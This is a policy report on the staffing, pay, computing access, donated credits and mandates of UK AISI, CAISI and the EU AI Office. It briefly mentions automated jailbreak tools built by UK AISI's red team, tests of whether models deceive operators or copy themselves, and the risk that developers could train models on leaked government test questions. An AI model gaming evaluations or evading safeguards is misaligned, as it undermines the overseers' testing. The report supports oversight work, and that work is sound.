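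CAISI might get access to the Department of Energy's supercomputers faster through a direct agreement with the department, whose laboratories also have nuclear and biological experts. Transformer reported that the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which is one reason some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI there. The arrangement at Los Alamos suggests that CAISI could also use such machines for classified tests, which its agreements with developers allow. A direct agreement or classified testing would help more than a large general allocation of computing time, because CAISI mostly tests closed models that it can't run without the developers' help.

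The US National AI Research Resource and EuroHPC, the partnership behind Europe's largest public supercomputers, mainly serve researchers. They are better suited to long studies of open models than to urgent tests before a model's launch. They could still add to oversight capacity indirectly, by letting universities check official findings and train people whom CAISI or the AI Office might later hire. The AI Office will need its own large computers less often than one would expect from its wide powers, because it can examine most closed models through the developer's interface.

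### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. That is twice the government's spending on the lab and about three times UK AISI's annual budget. The lab can spend the credits on the two companies' models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. HM Treasury did not say how long the credits will last or what conditions they carry.

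The credits are probably worth less than £200 million in cash. A company can supply spare computing time for less than it charges customers, and the lab can't use the credits to pay scientists or buy a rival's model. The credits also don't directly add to Britain's capacity to oversee frontier AI, because the lab's job is not to test the companies' models.

There is still a good case for testing with credits. Chips would not give a government access to a closed model, and they lose value quickly and need electricity and engineers whether or not anyone is testing. With credits, an institute can run thousands of tests in the week before a launch and almost none the week after. Even at full price, a year of one-attempt tests in the example above would cost less than $1 million, a negligible expense for a developer worth hundreds of billions if it donated the credits.

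Credits are useful only while the model is available. In June 2026, American export controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison that it had switched both models off for every customer because it could not separate foreign nationals from other users. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In the meantime, a foreign laboratory could not have spent Anthropic credits on either model.

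Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, argues that a country renting its AI from abroad can have it switched off by someone else, and should build more of its own computing capacity. He is right about the risk, but more British chips would not have restored access to either model. They would have let British users switch to an open-weight model, which might have been good enough for a hospital but would not have helped a tester whose job was to examine Mythos 5.

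UK AISI had the same problem in September, when it could not test Mythos 5.1 before release. By then, the EU's ENISA had begun testing the older Mythos 5, after months of talks. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too strong, since UK AISI was testing new models again in October. But its large budget and reserved supercomputer time did not prevent the problem in September.

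Donated credits may also influence what a laboratory studies. A team with free access to two companies' models will tend to build its tools around them and may neglect Google's models or the Chinese open-weight ones. It may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about a donor while waiting for that donor to renew the credits. The British credits could create this pressure indirectly, because UK AISI might have to criticise a company whose donation another part of the government needs. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has used credits in this way, and UK AISI has published many weaknesses in their models while depending on them for access.

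Testing through a developer's interface also makes it hard for the government to keep its questions secret, whoever pays for the computing. The developer's computers process every question, so the company could learn what the government is testing for and train the next model to do well on those questions. An agreement not to store or read the questions would reduce this risk, but the government would find it hard to check that the company was complying.

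Governments could avoid most of the problems with donated credits by paying for their core tests themselves and using credits for extra research. UK AISI can afford this, while CAISI would find it harder. Governments that accept credits could ask for a fixed term of several years, notice before any withdrawal and a written promise that the donor has no say over tests or publication. Such a contract would bind the company but could not protect a foreign laboratory from another American export order.

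## Pay, vetting and recruitment

Governments need to keep good testers for years, whereas they can rent computing power for short periods. UK AISI and CAISI each advertise top salaries of a little under $200,000 a year, about a fifth of what technical staff at a leading AI company can earn. Both bodies have still hired people from such companies. Pay is a serious obstacle to recruitment, but security clearance may be a bigger one for some posts.

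### What each employer pays

Transformer reported in 2025 that technical workers at top AI companies could easily earn seven-figure pay packages, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. The table compares this with public-sector pay. The dollar figures are rough conversions, at $1.33 to the pound and $1.18 to the euro.

| Employer and post | Annual pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company, technical staff | Packages of $1 million or more | $1 million or more |
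| UK AISI, top level | £145,000 | $193,000 |
| CAISI, research scientist | Up to $197,200 | $197,200 |
| AI Office, contract post, 5 to 17 years' experience | About €60,400 | $71,000 |
| AI Office, contract post, 17 years' experience or more | About €77,300 | $91,000 |
| AI Office, temporary post, top of the advertised range | About €175,200 | $207,000 |

The figures are not fully comparable. Company packages usually include shares, which may lose value before staff can sell them. EU staff pay little tax and often receive allowances. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, calculates that a contract worker with an expatriation allowance takes home about €4,880 a month on a basic salary of €5,034. The low tax and allowances make Brussels more competitive with London than it appears in the table, but they barely affect the comparison with AI companies.

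The British and American maximums are nearly equal, so top salaries can't explain why UK AISI has grown so much larger than CAISI.

### The British allowance

UK AISI divides each technical salary into a base salary and a technical allowance. Staff receive the allowance in their normal pay and can spend it as they like. The AI Security Institute's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* lists a top-level salary of £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. These posts are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists because, the institute says, they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

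The split lets the institute pay far more than the base salary without raising the base. It also saves money on pensions, because the government contributes 28.97% of the base salary only. For a top-level employee with a base of £68,770 and advertised total pay of £145,000, the contribution is about £19,900 a year. It would be about £42,000 if the whole £145,000 were base salary.

The institute has since changed the split between base and allowance at the top level. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a notice with a September 2026 deadline, lists a base of £74,605, up £5,835, and an allowance of £70,395, down by the same amount. The total is still £145,000, so staff at this level gained some pension but no extra pay. The pay ranges at the four lower levels have not changed.

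The scheme makes UK AISI more competitive with other British research employers than with AI companies. The lowest technical level pays £65,000 to £75,000, while The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has offered senior research associates up to £58,482. UK AISI can outbid a public research institute for a promising young scientist, but it has less to offer someone who already earns $1 million.

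### The American pay ceiling and "tours of duty"

Most federal scientists receive a national base rate plus a supplement that depends on where they work. By law, the total can't exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, a pay scale for senior appointed officials. That rate is $197,200 in 2026, according to the Federal Register. In NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff in the Dallas area, the three highest steps all pay that amount.

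The $197,200 salary ceiling matters most in San Francisco, one of the two cities where CAISI has offered research posts, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The highest base rate on the general federal scale is $164,301, and the NIST (2026) pay chart for the area adds 46.34%. That would bring the salary to about $240,000, roughly $43,000 above the ceiling. If Congress gave CAISI $100 million, it could hire many more scientists, but under these rules it still couldn't pay any of them a salary above the ceiling. H.R. 9363 would allow CAISI to hire up to 15 experts outside the ordinary rules.

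CAISI can hire faster by using direct-hire authority, which applies to occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Ordinarily, officials rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct hire skips these steps, so everyone who meets the minimum qualifications goes straight to the official who makes the choice.

Some of the hiring paperwork still suits a general office job better than a research post. NIST advertised for an AI research scientist under a federal category for IT specialists. Applicants had to show experience of customer service and attention to detail, and could not use a degree to qualify. Officials would read only the first two pages of a résumé, so a scientist with a long list of publications would have to leave most of them out.

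Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", fixed periods of public service between private jobs. A researcher may accept a large pay cut for two years but not for a whole career. CAISI's appointments already suit such tours, because NIST can extend them for up to four years without another competition.

The drawback is that CAISI constantly has to replace staff. Japan's institute estimated that CAISI has 60 people. If that is right and each person stays four years, CAISI has to hire 15 people a year to stay the same size, or 30 if each stays two years. A tester who expects to return to an AI company also has a reason not to offend it.

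### European contract grades

Most graduates who join the AI Office on a contract enter at one of three grades, depending on their years of experience. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) sets out the usual rule: grade 13 for less than five years, grade 14 for five to 17 years, and grade 16 for 17 years or more. The basic monthly salaries are €4,449, €5,034 and €6,445, according to the pay table of Fusion for Energy, the EU's nuclear fusion agency (*Remuneration*, 2025).

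This scale suits an established profession better than frontier AI. A researcher with four years' experience training some of the most advanced models would enter at the lowest of the three grades. A software engineer with 17 years' experience who had only recently turned to AI could enter at the highest and earn about €2,000 a month more.

The Commission can pay specialists more by hiring them as temporary agents, a separate category of staff. A European Commission (2025) notice for the AI Office's compliance unit covered grades AD5 to AD12. Basic pay for those grades runs from €6,153 to €14,604 a month, according to Fusion for Energy. Probably few recruits start near the top, because salaries in the office's 2025 job postings went no higher than about $120,000. But even the lowest of these grades pays more than a new contract worker with 16 years' experience would get.

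The roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 are all contract posts, so the office's main expansion uses the less generous pay scale. In August 2026, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* still blamed slow recruitment largely on rigid EU pay.

### What £120 million could buy

UK AISI's October increase of £120 million over three years, or £40 million a year, would pay for about 240 researchers at its top level if it were spent on nothing else. Each would cost about £165,000 a year before payroll tax, with the pension contribution calculated on the older base salary. The newer split raises that to about £166,600, which hardly changes the number of researchers.

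The real number will be lower, because the money may also have to pay for tokens, servers, grants and offices, and technical staff need non-technical colleagues. Transformer reported that UK AISI had around 250 employees in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical, or nearly two other employees for each technical one. The three-year period is also a guess.

The institute could hire more people at lower salaries. A researcher on £90,000, in the middle of the second-lowest level, costs about £104,000 with pension. If half of the new money went on technical pay, it would fund about 120 people at the top level or 190 at this lower one. Either number would at least roughly double the institute's technical staff.

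UK AISI probably could not hire so many people quickly. Its technical staff grew from about 90 in August 2025 to more than 100 in March 2026. If it gained only ten people in those seven months, adding 120 at that rate would take about seven years. It may have gained more than ten, and its budget may have limited hiring. But with the new money, recruitment will probably limit growth more than the budget does, especially for senior researchers and people with high security clearances.

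Money looks like the tighter limit for CAISI. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) advertised a salary range of $121,785 to $197,200. If the centre's 60 or so people earned $160,000 each, near the middle of that range, salaries alone would take $9.6 million of its $10 million appropriation. Some may earn less, or another body may pay them. Still, the centre could hardly hire many more people on its present budget, even if good candidates were available.

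### Clearance, residence and citizenship

UK AISI can sponsor visas for the foreign researchers it hires. Everyone needs a basic background check, and some posts also need national security vetting. According to UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the two middle levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, which gives access to the most sensitive material, usually requires at least ten, so an American who moved to London in 2026 might not qualify until 2036.

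This rule matters for research on biological and chemical weapons. A recruitment notice reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* asked for people who could pass Developed Vetting, which it described as "largely restricted to UK nationals". The institute may therefore have to choose its weapons experts almost entirely from UK nationals, although it can recruit from most of the world for people to attack a model's safeguards.

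CAISI hires only American citizens and has stricter requirements for some cyber posts. For one hacking specialist post, NIST required applicants to already hold a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. This spares the centre a long wait for vetting, but it excludes even brilliant security researchers who have worked only at AI companies. Most people who qualify already work for the government or its contractors, and hiring one from the National Security Agency gives CAISI another tester without increasing the government's total.

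The AI Office requires EU citizenship and at least a working knowledge of a second EU language, so an Irish engineer who speaks only English can't apply. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists is very small. Many move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Selection also takes time. A technical applicant to UK AISI may face six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. This is reasonable for a job with access to unreleased models, but a company can make an offer in the meantime. In 2026 the institute's *Expression of Interest* also invited applications for work it expected to need more than a year later, on controlling future AI agents. Recruiters can contact these applicants if a post opens at the institute or in a related government team, which should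 save time.

### Company shares and political background

CAISI's scientists must disclose their finances confidentially within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. The AI Office also applies conflict-of-interest rules to its new posts. Such rules can be awkward for people from AI companies, who may own shares worth many times their government salary. They may have to sell the shares or avoid work involving the company that issued them.

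If CAISI hired four testers from OpenAI and all four kept their shares, they would know OpenAI's models better than anyone else at the centre but might not be allowed to test them. Barring them would still be sensible, since a tester shouldn't profit from finding a model safe. Governments could limit this loss of expertise by giving recruits more time to sell their shares and assigning them to other companies' models until they do.

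CAISI's applicants may also worry about political tests. NIST may put a recruit on a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless officials certify in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The officials can consider the agency's interests and goals as well as the recruit's performance. Applicants also receive four essay questions, but the answers are optional and unscored.

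This wording could be harmless in practice, and it is weak evidence that officials reject people for their politics. The removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director gives other Anthropic staff a stronger reason to hesitate.

### Who leaves and who accepts less

None of the three bodies appears to publish how many staff resign or where they go. The known departures do not show a rush to AI companies, and at least two people who left the AI Office went to UK AISI.

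UK AISI has had turnover among its senior leaders even as it has grown. By November 2026 its careers page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Jade Leung had also given up her full-time job. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a nonprofit research organisation, but planned to keep advising the institute. Less senior researchers rarely publish an essay when they leave, so some may have gone to companies without outsiders noticing.

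Irving's career is also good evidence that mission can outweigh pay. He had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he took his first government job. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. He expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice, but later decided he had been wrong, because independent researchers could try approaches that AI companies neglected. He also found that research at the institute could influence government decisions unusually directly.

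His account is partly an advertisement, since he was encouraging other senior researchers to apply for his job. But he had made the choice himself, and the institute has hired other people from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. He also wrote that friction with the rest of government had fallen because the institute had earned more freedom through good results.

These attractions depend on how a government treats its testers. UK AISI offers researchers early access to models and the chance to publish, so a loss of access like the one in September 2026 could hurt recruitment as well as testing. CAISI's job notice for a research scientist included writing papers and publicising results. A halt to publishing its model assessments makes that offer less convincing, and CAISI can't offer a higher salary to compensate.

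### Higher pay, secondments and contractors

Britain could pay more. Raising UK AISI's allowance by £100,000 for 30 senior researchers would cost £3 million a year before payroll tax, because the allowance adds nothing to pension contributions. That is 7.5% of the extra £40 million. Top pay would reach £245,000, or about $326,000, which would not match a $1 million package but might be enough for people who want the job and can't afford to take it at current pay. The raise would also be hard to defend to other civil servants, whose skills may be scarce too.

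Secondments avoid some of the limits on pay because the researcher works for the government while still employed elsewhere. UK AISI uses secondments and consulting contracts. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI has invited experts to work with it as federal employees, as guest researchers or through nonprofit groups. Neither body appears to publish how many people it gets this way. Universities are the safest source, since a researcher on loan from an AI company would have a conflict of interest.

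Such arrangements don't always pay better. Another NIST group offered an associate researcher $80,000 to work alongside its staff for a year without becoming a federal employee. That is well below CAISI's starting salary for a scientist.

Contractors can fill short-term gaps. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) gives standard rates of about $349 to $630 a day, while someone on $1 million a year earns roughly $3,800 per working day. NIST can exceed these rates to match a consultant's private salary if it has supporting documents, and this exception could be useful to CAISI.

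### AI tools that do part of the testing

UK AISI's Misuse Red Team, which looks for ways to bypass models' safeguards, is building software to automate some of its attacks. In one approach, an AI model writes and revises the attacks. The team has also published an automated attack method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. CAISI has advertised for researchers to evaluate and improve automated scoring, in which software grades a model's answers.

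Suppose an evaluation takes 100 hours of staff time, 60 of them spent running attacks and grading answers. If such tools did three quarters of that part, the evaluation would take 55 hours, and the same staff could do about 1.8 times as many. Even if the tools did all of it, staff would still spend 40 hours on each evaluation, so they could do at most 2.5 times as many.

No institute appears to have published a measurement of this saving, and checking the tools would use up some of it. An automated attacker that misses a weakness could make a model look safer than it is. A grader built on a developer's model could share the blind spots of the model under test, or stop working if the developer withdrew access. People with the right clearance would probably still have to judge whether an answer about a pathogen was dangerous.

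The tools would be particularly useful to UK AISI because it could spend some of its new money on more testing without hiring more people. CAISI could also do more testing, but it would have to pay for the extra tokens from a budget that may already go almost entirely to salaries.

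## Government programmes that compete for the same specialists

Most of the AI specialists that governments recruit work on adoption, meaning the government's own use of AI in public services, administration and defence. By November 2026 one American programme, the US Tech Force, had placed about 500 engineers in federal agencies, roughly eight times the 60 or so people thought to work at CAISI. Total federal AI hiring is therefore a poor measure of growth in oversight, because it can rise fast even if CAISI gains nobody.

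### The hiring drive of 2023–2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also launched a National AI Talent Surge. In its first five months, agencies hired more than 150 people directly, and two existing programmes for technologists added 22, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2024) put the total for the first year at more than 250.

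The hiring drive was meant to help agencies use AI, build regulatory and policy expertise, and strengthen research. The regulatory part could have added a good deal to oversight, but most of the work officials described was helping agencies use AI. The White House (2024) said new staff were looking at how AI could help with permits, advising on federal AI investments and writing policy for the government's own use of AI. TIME reported that others worked on Social Security waiting times, tax filing and veterans' medical care. The Department of Homeland Security planned to hire 50 people for an AI Corps that would work on areas including air travel, border security and child protection.

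The totals also use a broad definition that includes "AI-enabling" roles, such as product managers, lawyers and the recruiters who hire AI staff. They exclude the Pentagon, which planned to hire more than 9,000 AI and AI-enabling staff by fiscal 2025, compared with about 500 planned by all other agencies combined.

### The cuts of 2025

*Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) cites former officials who said that most of the 200 or more experts had lost their jobs by April 2025. The think tank Brookings pointed out that many were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss.

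The new administration also broke up older technology teams. In March 2025 it closed 18F, which helped agencies build digital services (Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025)). It turned the US Digital Service, which had brought private-sector technologists into government since 2014, into the US DOGE Service. By June 2026 the government had lost about 16,700 more IT workers than it had hired (Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026)).

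The cuts also affected security and oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the cyber defence agency CISA lost nearly 40% of its staff in 2025. Lawfare noted that planned dismissals at NIST also put the AI Safety Institute at risk. Programmes to adopt AI and programmes to oversee it may compete for people when agencies are hiring, but a general cut can shrink both.

The US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, fared better than some other programmes and graduated its largest class in July 2026, according to Robles (2026), *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*.

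### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the Tech Force in December 2025, partly to refill the posts that the cuts had emptied. OPM aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two-year terms. Their salaries of $150,000 to $200,000 are close to CAISI's. They work for individual departments, including Defense, Treasury, Health and Commerce. OpenAI, xAI and about 30 other companies have agreed to provide training or lend managers to the programme.

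Tech Force's advertised projects are AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services, according to Global Government Forum's *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent*. OPM director Scott Kupor gave examples including AI for defence, new software for the tax and Social Security agencies, and reform of the Medicare health system. The Institute for Law and AI's *US Tech Force* notes that the listed projects do not include evaluating AI models, though it describes such work as a good fit for the programme.

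Tech Force hiring started slowly. In April 2026, OPM had more than 700 vetted candidates, and the Treasury's chief information officer claimed to have recruited over 100 of them (FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*). But only 10 people across the government had started work by May, and about 60 by June. In mid-November the figure was about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

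That is an increase of nearly 90 people a month since June. At that pace the programme would reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year after its first candidates went to agencies. Officials blamed the slow hiring on lengthy onboarding and federal hiring rules that favour military veterans. The full 1,000 would replace only about 6% of the IT workers the government had lost.

### The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

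In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office leads the department's use of AI and supports the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders follow a battle and make sense of intelligence. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a generative AI hub with 1.7 million users, according to ExecutiveGov. The department said existing programmes would continue unchanged, so the new name is not evidence of new staff or a new purpose.

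The office has become harder to track since the change. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that the office's website now names only two leaders and cites an anonymous source who said several senior posts were unfilled, but she gives no headcount.

In July the Pentagon awarded Accenture $821 million for work on one data platform, which is 82 times CAISI's current annual appropriation. The contract probably runs for several years and pays for far more than AI specialists, but it shows how much more money is available for adopting AI than for testing it.

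### Counting adoption and oversight posts

No official source appears to divide federal AI staff into adoption and oversight, so the division below is an estimate. It counts a post as oversight if the person tests frontier models or makes or enforces rules for their developers. Someone who writes rules for an agency's own chatbot counts under adoption. Where only a programme's total headcount is public, the estimate uses its job types and stated tasks in place of individual duties.

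The best evidence on the Tech Force is a list of candidates that agencies could hire in June. *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) lists 431 software engineers, 209 data analysts and 271 project managers. None of these pools was for AI evaluation or regulation. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is one of the employers, so a few engineers may still have gone to such work. The estimate therefore allows up to 5%.

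The staff of the 2023–2024 drive are harder to divide by aim. If they had been split evenly among its three aims, about 83 of the 250 would have worked on regulation and policy. The number working on oversight was probably lower, because some of the regulation and policy staff wrote policy for the government's own use of AI.

| Group | People | Adoption or other work | Testing or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
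| Hiring drive, first year | About 250 | At least 167 | At most 83 |
| Tech Force, November 2026 | About 500 | 475–500 | 0–25 |
| CAISI, 2026 | About 60 | 0 | About 60 |

Most of the people in the first row have left. The other two rows give 475 to 500 adoption posts and 60 to 85 oversight posts, or about six to eight adoption posts for each oversight post.

This ratio leaves out any secret testing team at the NSA, which would lower it, and the Pentagon's adoption staff, who would raise it a great deal. If the Pentagon had brought in even a quarter of the 9,000 people it once planned to hire, and all of them worked on adoption, the ratio would be above 30 to one.

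Britain's ratio of adoption specialists to oversight staff is probably lower than America's. UK AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, so Britain would need about 1,500 adoption specialists to match even the lower American ratio. The Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for civil servants, is far smaller than that, but departments also have their own AI and data teams. Together, departments might reach 1,500, which would be only 0.3% of a civil service of roughly half a million.

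The European Commission may be the exception. It has 72 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units and has proposed 38 more. On the adoption side, a group of outside advisers recommended in October that the Commission appoint a chief AI officer and an AI officer in each of its departments, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). The Commission has roughly 30 main policy departments, so this would mean about 30 posts, some of which existing officials might fill. The Commission has not adopted the advice. The comparison also leaves out the Commission's ordinary IT staff, many of whom will end up working with AI.

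### How far the two kinds of work overlap

Installing AI in public services and testing frontier models require different skills, so a specialist in one might not be able to do the other. An engineer who installs a chatbot in a benefits office has to connect it to old databases, stop it from revealing personal records and check that it states the rules correctly. A frontier tester working on a biological weapons evaluation, for example, may have to invent a task that no model has attempted, give the model the right tools and decide whether a failure reflects the model's limits or a badly designed test.

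The two jobs have more in common below that level. CAISI classified its evaluators as IT specialists, the same federal job category as the Tech Force's engineers. CAISI's job notice for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* calls for experience in machine learning or software engineering, and the job includes building the software that runs the tests. A good software engineer could do much of that work without being an expert on AI risk.

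Government programmes probably compete most for security engineers. In April 2026 the Tech Force added a cybersecurity role because agencies had asked for one. CAISI needs security engineers to test whether models can break into networks, and CISA has lost many of its own. CAISI and the programmes it competes with also want managers who can keep a technical project moving through government.

A small overlap between the Tech Force's recruits and the specialists CAISI needs could matter a lot because CAISI is so small. If 47% of the Tech Force's 500 recruits are software engineers, as in the June candidate pools, that is about 235 people. If one in ten of them could learn to evaluate frontier models, those 23 or 24 people would equal about 40% of CAISI's staff.

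### Does adoption drain oversight?

There is a case that Tech Force competes with CAISI for specialists. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that testing experts were even harder to recruit than other government staff, FedScoop reported. Every engineer who takes a Tech Force job is unavailable to CAISI for two years. In July, OPM told agencies to plan their hiring around the adoption of new technology, according to MeriTalk, which gives managers an official reason to favour jobs focused on adoption.

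But competition from the Tech Force can't be the main reason CAISI is small, because CAISI could not have hired those 24 engineers anyway. At $160,000 each, they would cost about $3.8 million a year, and salaries may already take nearly all of CAISI's $10 million.

That could change if Congress provided the $28 million the president has requested. If half of the extra $18 million went on salaries, CAISI could hire about 56 more people, almost doubling its staff. It would then be recruiting while the Tech Force was still trying to fill its first 1,000 places.

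The competition may affect Britain sooner because UK AISI has money to spend. The vulnerability centre and the cyber defence programme in the October Budget will probably need the same security engineers as UK AISI. An engineer who wants to protect hospitals may find that work just as worthwhile as testing models.

### Does adoption feed oversight?

The argument that adoption helps oversight is more speculative but partly plausible. Officials who use AI every day should find it easier to understand a tester's report, and a minister's adviser who has watched a model invent a legal citation may ask better questions about a developer's safety claims. In the task force's 2024 survey of 161 federal employees, more than half had no access to generative AI tools at work or did not know of any.

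Departments that buy AI also need someone to test it. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), AI researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books flights. Older tests checked only whether the agent had made the right booking, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. A department that wants to use agents and an institute that studies loss of control both need a way to examine every step. If departments paid for better methods, institutes could use them too.

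An agency buying an AI product mainly wants to know whether it will do its job. A tax agency has no particular need to know whether its chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen, and is unlikely to pay to test for that. Government purchasing will therefore probably add more to testing for reliability and ordinary security than to testing for catastrophic risks.

The third possible benefit is that Tech Force engineers could later move to CAISI. The Tech Force posts in the June list were at grade GS-14, and CAISI's most senior evaluator posts require a year of suitable experience at that level. A Tech Force engineer who had led a technical team could therefore qualify for one. LawAI wants the White House to let people who complete the programme take permanent federal jobs without competing against the public. This would help CAISI less than many other agencies, because CAISI can already hire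 quickly through direct-hire authority.

The timing is poor, however, because the first recruits started in the spring of 2026 and their two years will not end until the spring of 2028. The partner companies have also promised to consider them for jobs, and some of those companies build the models that CAISI tests. Unless CAISI makes a similar offer, the Tech Force may supply more specialists to the developers than to the government bodies that oversee them.

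Adoption will probably neither help nor harm CAISI much in 2027, because the help would come too late and the harm depends on money that CAISI doesn't have.

### People who have moved between the two

If adoption programmes were already supplying staff for oversight, some people should have moved between the two, but there seem to be no clear public examples. The three CAISI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would have worked on coordination, not adoption. Jade Leung's jobs at UK AISI and as the prime minister's adviser come closer to an example, but she held them at the same time.

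Moves between adoption programmes and industry are easier to find than moves from adoption into testing. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Super Intelligence Office, led the Pentagon's Project Maven and later worked at Amazon Web Services before returning to government in January 2026. Less senior staff may have moved into testing without anyone reporting it, especially within the security agencies.

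Two senior American officials are involved in both kinds of work. Kupor, whose office runs the Tech Force, and Emil Michael, to whom the head of the Pentagon's AI office reports, are both vice-chairs of the Super Intelligence Force. Kupor could create a Tech Force pool for model evaluators, as he did for cybersecurity when agencies asked. But agencies have to pay for the people they take, so CAISI would still need the money to employ them.

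## Whether the capacity is aimed at catastrophic risk or competitiveness

UK AISI still works on catastrophic risk, including the loss of human control over AI. CAISI also looks for chemical and cyber dangers, but all the models it has publicly assessed over the past year appear to have been Chinese. About a quarter of the EU AI Office's staff work in its safety unit.

These conclusions rest on mandates, spending and published work, none of which is fully reliable. Ministers can rewrite a mandate without changing what staff do. Spending is a better guide, though the money may not be used for the purpose named in the budget. Published work shows what staff have done, but governments keep some of the most important results secret.

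### The British mandate

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new institute the task of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test whether models helped people commit cyber crimes or obtain weapons, how well safeguards worked, and whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself. It would also evaluate harm to society, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.

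Ministers hoped even then that safer AI would lead to wider adoption, but they gave the work of promoting adoption to other officials. The taskforce that became the institute had also been looking for uses of AI in public services and ways to strengthen British AI. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that those jobs stayed in the science department.

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, to study crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", which was hard to reconcile with these changes.

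That announcement did not mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) raised it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. He had also told the institute to test both open and closed models from any country.

The institute's later work fits the letter better than the press release. Of the seven research areas UK AISI gives as examples, three concern loss of control: whether models behave as intended, how people can control models that don't, and how well models can act on their own. Two others, on human influence and society's resilience, continue part of the original work on social harm, but discrimination is not among the seven.

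### The American mandate

According to NIST, the US institute's 2024 strategy started from the principle that beneficial AI depends on AI safety. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) replaced this with six tasks, several of which concern competition with other countries.

| | UK AISI after February 2025 | CAISI after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
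| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Safety as the stated basis of its work |
| Kept | Weapons, cyber attacks, safeguards and loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers and tests for national security risks |
| Added or made more prominent | Fraud, child sexual abuse images and work with defence scientists | Assessing foreign models and their adoption, looking for back doors in them, resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation and seeking American dominance of AI standards |

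Commentators disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the centre's main role more or less unchanged. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift in priority from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and competitiveness. FedScoop was right that the testing would continue, but Carvao's view better explains the centre's new tasks, which include resisting foreign regulation, something a body concerned only with dangerous models would have no reason to do.

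The Commerce Department also told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. In 2025 an official could have used that phrase to exclude loss of control as too speculative, but that would be harder after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

The change of name to CAISSI in autumn 2026 is weak evidence about the center's purpose. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". The presidential order behind the change defines "super intelligence" as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

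### Britain's October package

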